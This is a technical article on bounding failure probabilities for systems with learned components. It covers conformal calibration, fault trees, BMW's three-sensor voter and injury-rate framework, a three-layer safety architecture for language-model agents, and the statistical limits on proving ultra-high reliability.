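For two different models calibrated on the same examples, the increase depends on whether their scores rise and fall together. If the scores are independent, so are the thresholds, and sharing the sample causes no increase. The same dependence affects tests for unusual data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that Fisher's method, which combines test results as if they were independent, fails when the results come from one calibration sample.

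There are two ways to propagate confidence bounds through the gates. The Bonferroni method works as before. Monte Carlo simulation gives tighter limits if the calibration samples are separate and the failures are independent. The simulation is the one already described for c-boxes, because Beta(l, n + 1 − l) is also the right-hand edge of the c-box for l − 1 failures. For fixed components, it was unclear whether the simulation always gives a valid confidence limit. Here the limit is exact, because each component's true miscoverage varies across calibration samples according to this beta distribution. For two components calibrated at 1% on 999 examples each, the simulated 95% limit is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for an AND gate and 2.8% for an OR gate. The Bonferroni limits are 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.4%.

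Buehler's construction, however, is invalid for conformally calibrated components. Its limits are tighter because several components are unlikely to all have no failures in testing unless they are good. A conformal threshold set at the highest calibration score always gives no failures on the calibration data, however poor the model is. The table compares two fixed components that each passed 1,000 tests with two components whose thresholds are each set at the highest of 1,000 calibration scores.

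| | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Buehler's 95% limit for the fixed components | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Exact 95% limit for the calibrated components | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| How often Buehler's limit would be too low for the calibrated components | 12% | 20% |

An analyst who enters "no failures in 1,000" for a calibrated component and then pools the records claims too much. Buehler's construction requires freezing the threshold and testing the component on new examples. Zwart also recommends such an audit sample, but because coverage leaves out much of what matters in operation.

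### Is miscoverage the failure in the tree?

Miscoverage means that the set omits the true label, but this omission is not always dangerous. If the set for a pedestrian contains only "cyclist", the car will probably brake anyway. If the set contains "pedestrian" along with ten other labels, there is no miscoverage, but the car may still drive on if its planner acts on the most probable label and that label is not "pedestrian".

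Two rules with the same coverage can also fail in different ways. Zwart distinguishes a wrong single answer from an empty set, which the system can treat as a reason to hand over or stop. Both count as misses for coverage, and the calibration levels don't determine how many misses are of each kind. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) extends the confidence guarantee to losses other than miscoverage, such as the share of a tumour that a segmentation model leaves out.

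The basic event has to be the failure that the system cannot tolerate, and the calibration sample has to contain only demands on which that failure can occur. If pedestrians appear in 2% of images, a detector with 1% miscoverage over all images could miss the pedestrians in half of those images. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating only on dangerous situations. Their driver warning system predicts the future distance to other cars and sounds an alarm when the prediction falls below a threshold. Miscoverage then means a dangerous situation without an alarm, which is a usable basic event with a probability per demand.

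Vovk measured the difference on a public collection of 4,601 messages. A spam filter calibrated on 999 mixed messages at a level of 5% had an average error rate of 5.8% over eight random splits. It was wrong on 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each kind of message, both error rates averaged just over 5%.

A bound on misses alone is easy to meet, since an alarm that always sounds never misses anything. For a car that must either brake or drive on, one threshold determines both the misses and the false alarms, and changing it to reduce one increases the other. If needless braking can also cause an accident, the tree needs a second basic event for it. The model's ability to tell the cases apart limits which pairs of miss and false-alarm rates the engineer can choose.

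The evidence for false alarms can come from the same data collection. If only images with pedestrians are used to set the threshold, the images without pedestrians remain an independent test of the finished detector. If it raises 30 false alarms in 2,000 such images, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its false alarm rate is 2.0%, before any division of δ between the two bounds.

### Average demands and hard ones

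The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the calibration sample, not to each input. Suppose a detector misses 15% of pedestrians in fog and 0.26% in clear weather, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. Its overall miss rate is about 1%, so a calibration at 1% would not reveal the high miss rate in fog. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats this gap between overall and conditional performance as something users have to measure separately.

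A conformal classifier cannot give a useful guarantee for every single input if inputs vary continuously. Vovk proves that a classifier guaranteeing at most α miscoverage for each input must, for almost every input, include any given label with probability at least 1 − α, so its sets would nearly always contain every label. A guarantee for each of a few recognisable groups is possible with a separate threshold per group. Each group then needs at least 299 calibration examples for a 95% confidence bound of 1%.

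Separate thresholds also make AND gates safer. If two sensors both have the miss rates in the fog example and fail independently within each kind of weather, they miss the same pedestrian with probability 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the product of their average miss rates. Calibrating each sensor to 1% in fog and 1% in clear weather reduces the joint probability to 1 × 10⁻⁴, but causes more false alarms in fog. It also doesn't remove shared causes within a group, such as a dirty windscreen in front of both sensors.

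A backup component likewise needs calibration on the demands that reach it, not on ordinary ones.

### When conditions change after calibration

If the conditions of use differ from those of the calibration sample, neither guarantee holds. Several methods restore some form of guarantee by replacing exchangeability with another assumption.

Reweighting suits a change in how often different inputs occur, as when engineers calibrate a car by day and night but customers drive it only at night. Park and colleagues assume they know the ratio of each input's frequency in the new conditions to its frequency in calibration, and that this ratio is at most b. They keep each calibration example with a probability proportional to its ratio, which leaves a smaller sample that represents the new conditions. On average 1/b of the examples are kept, so with b = 10 they need about 3,000 examples to end up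 with the 299 required for a 1% bound. Their method also allows for ratios known only within limits. In nine experiments with shifted image data, their prediction sets stayed within the intended 10% error limit, and older methods did not.

The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. This assumption may hold for night driving, but it fails if, for example, a new kind of scooter looks like a parked bicycle. No reweighting can represent conditions absent from the calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the confidence guarantee for a related method that keeps all the examples and weights their scores.

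Robust conformal prediction makes no assumption about which inputs become more common, but requires a limit on the total change. In the simplest version, if the change alters the probability of any event by at most half a percentage point, a 1% bound becomes 1.5%. For rare failures, this allowance can easily exceed the original bound, and the engineer has to justify it without data from the new conditions.

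Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the data. It enlarges its prediction sets after every miss and shrinks them slightly after every success. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions of a race car. The guarantee covers only the average error over a long run. With a starting level of 1% and a typical step size of 0.005, the formula the paper cites guarantees an average error below 2% only after about 20,000 outcomes. The misses can all fall in one week, which makes the average a poor input for an AND gate. The method also requires feedback after each prediction on whether it was right, and this may never arrive if a car overlooks a pedestrian who steps out of the way.

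Lin and colleagues also warn against treating every unfamiliar input as a failure. In their example, a controller trained to balance a pole on a cart still kept the pole upright when they changed its mass. A basic event called "input outside the training data" would therefore overstate the risk in such a system.

A learned component can change the conditions under which it was calibrated. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate a filter that takes over from an ordinary controller when a conformal bound indicates danger. Once active, the filter steers the system into situations that were rare in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues therefore run the complete system from new starting points and bound the probability that a whole run ends in failure. This assumes that the starting points resemble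 those in use. In a fault tree, a single basic event for the complete system replaces the separate ones for the controller and the filter, and its probability already includes any tendency of the two to fail together.

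## What have these methods shown on systems with learned components?

BMW has used the errors of learned components to calculate an injury rate for a car that regulators approved, but its published figures are illustrative. Other work is at an earlier stage. Researchers have verified two small simulated systems, estimated how often a single detector fails in different conditions, and proposed a calculation for language-model agents, though its inputs are still assumed.

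### From three sensors to an injury rate

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. Werling and colleagues published the framework behind it in March 2025. The three-sensor voter is one part of the framework's larger calculation of injuries per hour, and the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so the budget for all hazards together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

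Some hazards use very little of this budget. Trees falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause severe injuries about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, even if the car never reacted. That is 0.4% of the budget, and the engineers accept the risk.

A partly blocked lane is far more dangerous. The vehicle ahead steers around a car stopped between two lanes, and the automated car is suddenly heading for the stopped car. In the example, this happens once in 50 hours of operation and always ends in a crash unless the system reacts. If one crash in ten is fatal and the hazard may cause at most 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. Testing the whole system to that level would take about two million successful encounters, so the design relies on a vote among radar, lidar and camera.

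The engineers re-enact the encounter 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn at random from a distribution fitted to fleet data. The sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, the same counts as in the pedestrian example. The voter's failure probability is therefore again 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 22 times the permitted value.

Werling and colleagues recommend fault trees for early estimates but replace them later, because a basic event either happens or doesn't. A sensor that detects an obstacle late has only partly failed. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 15 metres before the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. A fault tree whose basic event is "not detected in time to stop" treats this like a collision at full speed.

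They use a Bayesian network instead, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities directly influence which others. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. For the blocked lane, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Fleet data supply the car's speed and the obstacle's angle and position. A Gaussian copula links their separate distributions and reproduces the correlations between them.
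2. A regression for each sensor predicts the distance at which it detects the obstacle, given these conditions, and adds a random error. The sensor may also miss the obstacle altogether, with the probability estimated from the track tests.
3. The car brakes once two sensors have reported the obstacle within the safety distance, so the middle of the three distances counts.
4. The remaining distance determines the collision speed, and accident statistics give the probability of an injury at that speed.

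A computer repeats these steps 100,000 times and averages the injury probabilities. The resulting probability of severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ± 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 7.5 times the budget for all hazards combined.

Complete misses by two sensors can account for at most a fifth of this risk, even if every such miss led to a severe injury. The rest comes mainly from encounters in which the car brakes too late. A fault tree with only "detected" and "missed" as sensor states would have omitted most of the risk.

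Werling and colleagues then looked for the inputs that most affect the risk and singled out the car's own speed. They decided against shortening the filter that suppresses false detections, which would cause needless braking, and against lowering the 60 km/h limit, which would make the system much less useful. In the fleet data, vehicles tended to stop between lanes when the next lane was congested, so the revised design limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The chosen limit is meant to keep the risk within budget, but they give no new risk figure.

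As in the voter example, Werling and colleagues chose numbers for clarity rather than realism, so neither the excess risk nor the repair describes the car that BMW sold. They write that the real system performs as expected on the road, but publish no data. Their account is good evidence that a manufacturer can use such a calculation through development and approval, but it doesn't show how accurate the predictions were.

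### What the ± leaves out

The ± in the result covers only simulation error. It is 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the simulated injury probabilities and n is the number of samples, and it indicates how much the average would vary between runs of the same model. Ten million samples would shrink it to about 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ but would add no information about the sensors.

Uncertainty about the sensors' miss probabilities affects the result only through their posterior means, and the distributions fitted to fleet data have no error estimates. The output is therefore a mean, such as the voter's 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, with no percentile or confidence bound on the risk.

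The interval may be too narrow even as a measure of simulation error. Werling and colleagues point out that the formula requires enough samples of rare but severe cases. At a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a run of 100,000 encounters contains on average about one in which two sensors miss the obstacle, and a third of runs contain none. A run with none underestimates both the risk and the simulation error. More samples would solve this problem, and the paper describes millions of samples as generally no difficulty for the simplified vehicle model.

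The risk figure also excludes programming errors and hardware faults. The framework handles these mainly through the development practices that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires, on the view that there is no accepted way to measure software reliability statistically.

### Where BMW's model assumes independence

In the model, the sensors can perform badly at the same time because their detection distances all depend on the same speed, angle and position. In the example, a higher speed shortens all three distances. But once these conditions are fixed, the model treats the remaining errors as independent. In the one regression the paper reports, the conditions explain 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, so the model treats about half of the variation as noise that the other sensors don't share. It always treats outright misses as independent.

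Werling and colleagues support this assumption by citing the sensors' different physical principles and the separate training data for the three neural networks. They also examine the training and evaluation tools for errors. Each estimate applies to one hazard only, so the blocked-lane model uses only tests with stationary obstacles and excludes the easier tests with moving ones.

But the same paper warns that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, and the obstacle here is stationary. Restricting the tests to stationary vehicles removes the problem only if all of them are about equally hard to detect. If some are harder for both sensors, the sensors' misses will still coincide. The paper suggests adding known common causes to the network or linking the regression errors with another copula, but it doesn't compare predicted with observed joint misses.

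The network therefore captures dependence well only if engineers find the right shared conditions. A test can easily miss one, as an example in the paper shows. Engineers look for the conditions that affect a sensor's detection distance, first changing one condition at a time while keeping the others at their low values. After 100 experiments, the obstacle's angle seems not to matter. They then test all 16 combinations of four conditions in 96 experiments and find that the angle has a large effect.

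Because the data came from a known formula, the reason is easy to trace. With angle and speed coded as −1 for low and +1 for high, the terms that contain the angle are

−2 × angle − 2 × angle × speed.

The two terms cancel at low speed and reinforce each other at high speed. The first set of experiments changed the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect. In the risk model, the effect of an overlooked condition becomes part of the noise. If the condition affects several sensors, the model underestimates how often they fail together, so Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak condition if it affects more than one sensor.

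### Errors that change the next input

A static fault tree treats every demand separately, but in a moving system, a wrong position estimate leads to a wrong movement, which changes where the camera takes its next picture. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) represents this feedback with an interval Markov decision process. This model has a set of states, the possible moves between them, and a lower and an upper limit for each uncertain probability.

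They divide the system's positions and speeds into small tiles, place the system in each tile and record the perception component's output. They then use Clopper-Pearson intervals to bound the probability of each possible output, and use the controller and the laws of motion to calculate which tiles the system can reach next. A program called a model checker finds the combination of possible moves and probabilities within the intervals that makes the system least likely to reach its goal. The result is a lower limit on the probability of success.

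In the first case study, a simulated agent has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The model uses 576 tiles with 200 position estimates each. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the lower limit on the probability of success ranges from 0.69 for the agent's usual starting point to 0.84 for a start close to the target.

The agent itself succeeded in every run of four test sets, each with 1,000 runs. One set supports a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, whereas the model's lower limit allows up to 31%. For this one task, running the system gives a far better bound with far less data. With the model, however, engineers can change the starting point or the controller and recalculate without collecting new perception data.

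The 95% confidence doesn't follow from the procedure, either, because Peper and colleagues divide δ among the possible reports within a tile but not among the tiles. If each tile's intervals may be wrong with probability 0.05, the Bonferroni bound for all 576 tiles together is 28.8, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. Dividing δ among the tiles as well would leave less than 0.0001 for each, which would widen the intervals and reduce the lower bound on the probability of success. As printed, the algorithm also computes intervals only for reports that occurred at least once, but by the rule of three, an error that never appeared in 200 samples could still have a probability of 1.5%.

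The result is also very sensitive to tile size. In a separate comparison with δ = 0.05, the lower limit was 0.036 for tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 for tiles 0.75 units wide and 0.9998 for tiles 0.5 units wide. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results of 0.69 to 0.84, which also used tiles 0.5 units wide.

The first study simulates perception with artificial noise rather than a trained network. In the second, a neural network estimates the position of a small car from noisy images as the car builds up momentum in a valley to climb a hill. The study's model has 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, and the lower limit on the probability of reaching the top within 200 steps is 0.9991.

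That figure applies to two reported starting states in which the car is already well up the hill and moving at or near its top speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations, the car reaches the top from either state within four steps even if the controller pushes it backwards throughout, so the result provides almost no evidence about the vision network. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that systems with nonlinear motion are difficult for their method, because coarse tiles make the limit too pessimistic and fine tiles make the model too large.

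### Does the model fit a new environment?

The intervals describe the environment where the data were collected. To decide whether they apply in another environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data there and switch to a Bayesian calculation. For each tile, they start from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the possible reports and update it with the new counts. They calculate how much of the posterior distribution lies inside the old intervals, and use the median of these amounts over all tiles as the score for the whole system.

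For the simulated agent, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests in the original environment. It was zero in all ten environments where the researchers added a large constant error to the agent's estimates. But even the mildest of these errors cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%, which a handful of ordinary runs would have revealed. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they couldn't be certain whether the old model still applied. The test therefore doesn't show whether the check would detect a rise in the failure rate from, for example, 0.1% to 1%, which would matter a great deal in a fault tree.

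The median score makes small changes harder to see. Peper and colleagues prefer it to the lowest score because tiles with little data score poorly even when nothing has changed. But their theorem about new environments needs the intervals to hold in all tiles at once, and the median is unaffected when perception fails completely in a few tiles, which may be where an accident happens.

### A separate error rate for each situation

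A simpler way to account for changing conditions is to estimate a learned component's failure probability separately in each. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has developed two such methods. Uncertainty wrappers give each class of situation a binomial upper bound on the error rate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a Bayesian estimate instead and keeps updating it with data from operation. For example, two rain conditions, two wind conditions and two daylight conditions combine into eight situations, each with its own estimate.

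CUBICS expresses each estimate in subjective logic, which separates the evidence for and against a claim from what remains unknown. After n tests, the unknown share is 2/(n + 2) with the usual prior weight of 2. With a prior failure probability of 1/2, the expected failure probability after x failures in n tests is (x + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula that BMW uses. The table compares the two methods when no failures are observed.

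| Tests in the situation | 95% binomial upper bound | Expected failure probability in CUBICS | Unknown share in CUBICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

The binomial bound can go into a fault tree as a confidence bound, but the CUBICS estimate is a mean that depends on a prior. The unknown share measures only how much weight the prior still has, not the margin of error.

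Splitting the data by situation makes the results more pessimistic under both methods. If 1,000 tests without a failure fall equally into eight situations, each situation has 125 tests, and its 95% upper bound is 2.4% instead of 0.3%. CUBICS also combines the situations into one overall figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. In this example that figure is 0.8%, compared with 0.1% if the tests are pooled, because the prior in effect adds one failure to every situation.

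When the car cannot identify its situation with certainty, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their estimated probabilities. This can blur the differences between situations that the method is meant to reveal. Suppose a detector fails in 10 of 100 encounters in fog and 1 of 1,000 in clear weather, and the system always gives the correct weather a probability of 90%. The estimated failure rate in fog is then 9.1 failures in 190 encounters, or 4.8%, less than half the true rate of 10%.

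Herd and colleagues tried CUBICS on synthetic data and on an object detector trained on a public collection of driving images. They report that it revealed weaknesses in particular conditions and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. They evaluate one component at a time and leave combining several to future work. They consider a single statistical model of a whole vehicle usually infeasible because nobody can reliably capture all the dependencies. BMW's framework partly avoids this difficulty by building a separate network for each hazard.

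When someone does combine such components, they should evaluate the fault tree with the rates for each situation and average only the final results, as in the earlier fog example. CUBICS provides the inputs for this, but an analyst who uses only its overall figure for each component loses the information about shared conditions.

### Three layers around a language-model agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper on language-model agents, proposes bounding the safety of the whole system from the reliability of three protective layers. Its example is a care-home robot that a carer asks to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. One layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. Another uses sensor data to decide whether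 the robot may act in current conditions. A third supervises its movements, for instance to limit the force of its arm.

Bensalem and colleagues count the system as safe only if all three layers work, so the layers' failures feed an OR gate. One layer can't make up for another's failure. A plan that respects every rule can still end in a collision, and perfect motion control doesn't keep the robot out of a room it shouldn't enter. Joint failures therefore have the opposite effect from those in the voter. For given failure probabilities of the layers, more overlap between failures makes it less likely that at least one layer fails.

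Bensalem and colleagues assign the layers failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Without information about dependence, the Boole-Fréchet bounds on the probability of a safe outcome are 0.77 and 0.90. They then assume that each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02. They add the joint failure probabilities of the three pairs to the lower limit and get 0.83, which they also call a lower limit.

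That step is wrong because it ignores cases in which all three layers fail. Each such case belongs to three pairs, so adding the pairs corrects for it once too often. In the paper's own table, a probability of 0.004 that all three layers fail gives an exact value of 0.826, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.83. The probability that all three fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, so the pairwise data put the probability of a safe outcome between 0.81 and 0.83, with the published value as the upper limit.

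A third calculation multiplies the probability that the first layer works, the probability that the second works given that the first does, and the probability that the third works given that both do. This chain rule is exact, and with the paper's values it gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. But these values imply that the first two layers fail together with probability 0.043, more than twice the 0.02 assumed before. The 0.857 and the 0.826 are therefore results for two different systems, so comparing them doesn't show which formula is better.

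Bensalem and colleagues also warn that more frequent joint failures raise the calculated safety while the true risk grows. By their definition of safety, this cannot happen if the layers' separate failure probabilities stay the same. The warning makes sense if a shared cause, such as a flaw in a language model that several layers use, also makes each layer fail more often, or if several simultaneous failures do more harm than one.

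The paper reports no measurements of its own and bases its illustrative values loosely on published tests of other systems. For the first layer, for example, it cites a tool that found 90.1% of the applicable rules and another that blocked every hazardous action in a set of robot tests. Neither result is the probability that a plan approved by that layer is safe. Bensalem and colleagues describe the bounds as a target for certification, not yet as certificates.

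They see the data as the main obstacle, because standard bounds require independent trials and each step of an agent depends on the steps before it. Counting a whole task as one trial, as in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, reduces this problem. For a fixed agent and tasks drawn independently from its conditions of use, about 300 tasks without an unsafe outcome support a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the rate of unsafe outcomes per task, even if the steps within a task depend on each other. Recording which layers failed in each task would also give the joint failure rates. The bound would apply only to that version of the agent and that mix of tasks.

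BMW's framework, the interval Markov model, CUBICS and the agent proposal all take their failure probabilities from sources other than conformal prediction, so none of them tests a fault tree whose basic events have conformal bounds. Bensalem and colleagues come closest to suggesting such a tree when they say that a form of conformal prediction for non-exchangeable data might be used to estimate the conditional probabilities in their chain rule. They add that the method still has to be extended to agents with several different layers.

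## How small a system failure probability can the evidence support?

Tests alone cannot support a 95% upper bound on failure probability below about 3/n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure. Redundancy, engineering judgment and fault trees allow much smaller figures, but each adds an assumption that the tests don't check. For a general-purpose AI model, even the test results are hard to interpret, because nobody can say what a representative demand is.

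### Three million tests or three thousand

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in a million demands. If one test fails, the number of tests required rises to 4.7 million.

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to support a small system failure probability. Suppose a system fails only if two channels both fail. If each channel has a failure probability below 10⁻³ and the two fail independently, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁶. Supporting each channel's bound takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure, or somewhat more if the analyst divides δ between the two bounds.

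| Assumption and method | Clean tests for a 95% bound of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Independent channels, Bonferroni | 3,700 of each channel |
| Independent channels, Buehler's construction | 1,500 of each channel |
| Any dependence, channels tested separately (Bishop and Povyakalo) | 1,500,000 of each channel |
| Any dependence, whole system tested | 3,000,000 of the system |

Assuming independence thus reduces the required testing about a thousandfold, but a few thousand tests cannot show whether the assumption holds. Suppose each channel fails on 0.1% of demands, but the second fails on 10% of the demands that defeat the first. The pair then fails with probability 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ calculated under independence. If engineers ran both channels on the same 3,000 demands, they would see no joint failure about three times out of four.

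### The limit for life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

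Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help either. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli then turn to a vote among three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If the programs run once a second and fail independently, the vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². (A failed vote takes two simultaneous failures, so half their upper figure is enough.)

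Even a long test can miss dependence between failures. In another of their examples, each program fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an analyst who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Experiments can therefore refute independence for unreliable software but cannot confirm it at the reliability levels that aircraft require.

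Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. A developer's good record adds little support. If n earlier projects all met their reliability goal, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten successes the next project has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Combining such evidence strengthens the claim, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

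At 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so requiring a rate that low is not absurd.

Many later writers credited the two with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can obtain. Cheap computing now allows far more simulated tests, so more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. An oracle that misses a tenth of all failures at random raises the bound by only 11%, but if it misses every failure of one kind, no number of tests can bound the probability of that kind.

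### BMW's reply

Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for the attempt to prove a car is safe only by driving it. In their view, engineers escape this trap by designing a redundant system that they understand well enough to test in parts.

Some of the saving does not require the sensors to be independent. In the blocked-lane example, showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes 6 million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that would take 300 million hours on the road, but engineers can re-enact or simulate the encounters one after another. Butler and Finelli make the same point about systems that rarely receive an input, though they add that a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second.

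By contrast, the hundredfold reduction in testing that BMW reports for the three-sensor voter comes entirely from assuming that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Confirming the result by experiment would take the same 270,000 clean encounters as testing the whole voter.

The disagreement is over whether an argument about the causes of failure can replace those encounters. Butler and Finelli accept such an argument for physical hardware faults if the components have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding. They reject it for software, whose faults come from human reasoning. A camera and a radar with trained detectors fall between these cases, because their physics differs but the people who label the training data may make the same mistake for both. BMW's argument is good evidence that the sensors fail together less often than three similar cameras would, but much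 weaker evidence for a particular number such as 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, bound the failure probability of a two-channel system without estimating how often the channels fail together. Channel A is highly reliable, and channel B is simple enough that analysis may show it has no faults. The pair can fail only if A fails and B contains a fault. Whether B contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives, so a demand that is hard for A doesn't make a fault in B more likely. If A fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands and B has a 1% probability of containing a fault, the pair's mean failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶, provided that the assessor's doubts about the two numbers are unrelated.

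That figure is only a mean, and if B does contain a fault, the pair may fail as often as A alone. By the formula above, justifying the 1% from past projects would take 98 comparable developments without a fault. A trained detector cannot serve as B, because it always makes some errors, but a simple emergency brake might.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

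Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a manufacturer aims for a rate a hundred times lower and is 90% confident, before any road tests, that its car achieves it. The manufacturer wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

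The worst prior for this claim puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and 10% just above the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car just worse than a human driver is the hardest unacceptable car to detect. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies them by about e^((p − ε)n), so the manufacturer needs

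n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

A plain 95% confidence bound takes 275 million. With only 10% initial confidence in the goal, the requirement rises to 476 million.

For a claim of 10⁻⁶ per demand, the same formula requires about 755,000 failure-free tests instead of 3 million if the assessor is initially 90% confident that the system achieves 10⁻⁸. At an initial confidence of about 50%, the formula no longer reduces the number of tests. At 95%, it requires no tests, so the method is only as reliable as the evidence for the initial confidence.

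That evidence can be hard to find. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight comparable cars that had all met the goal would give 90% confidence. But the goal is one death in 9 billion miles, and confirming that the earlier cars had met it would have taken many billions of miles of driving. A stronger case would have to come from the design, for example from a simple safety system that engineers can verify.

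Unlike a confidence bound, the method gives a probability that this particular system meets the target. It also protects against assumptions hidden in the shape of a convenient prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities this prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability, and the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

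The worst prior depends on both the claim and the data, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for a different claim can give an optimistic answer. With the same initial belief, a manufacturer that wants to show a rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile needs about 190 million miles without a fatality. If there is one fatality, it needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues allow the true rate to be as low as 10⁻¹⁵. With one fatality, the worst prior puts the 90% at that rate, where even one death would be extremely unlikely, so the fatality removes most of the manufacturer's initial advantage.

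The calculation also assumes that the failure probability is constant and that miles are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated, and according to Salako and Muhammad, even slight correlation can change the results considerably. They also find, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), that failure logs that don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously.

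### Failures that the tree leaves out

A fault tree's bound covers only the failures the tree lists. Suppose a tree gives a system failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that it omits a cause that would make the system fail once in 1,000 demands. The possible omission adds 10⁻⁵ to the mean failure probability, ten times the calculated figure. To reduce that contribution to 10⁻⁶, the analyst would need 99.9% confidence that the tree omits no such cause.

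Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend estimating the probability that a model's assumptions hold and including it in the result. The most cautious version assumes that the system fails if any assumption is violated. With 1% doubt about the tree, the bound then cannot fall below 0.01.

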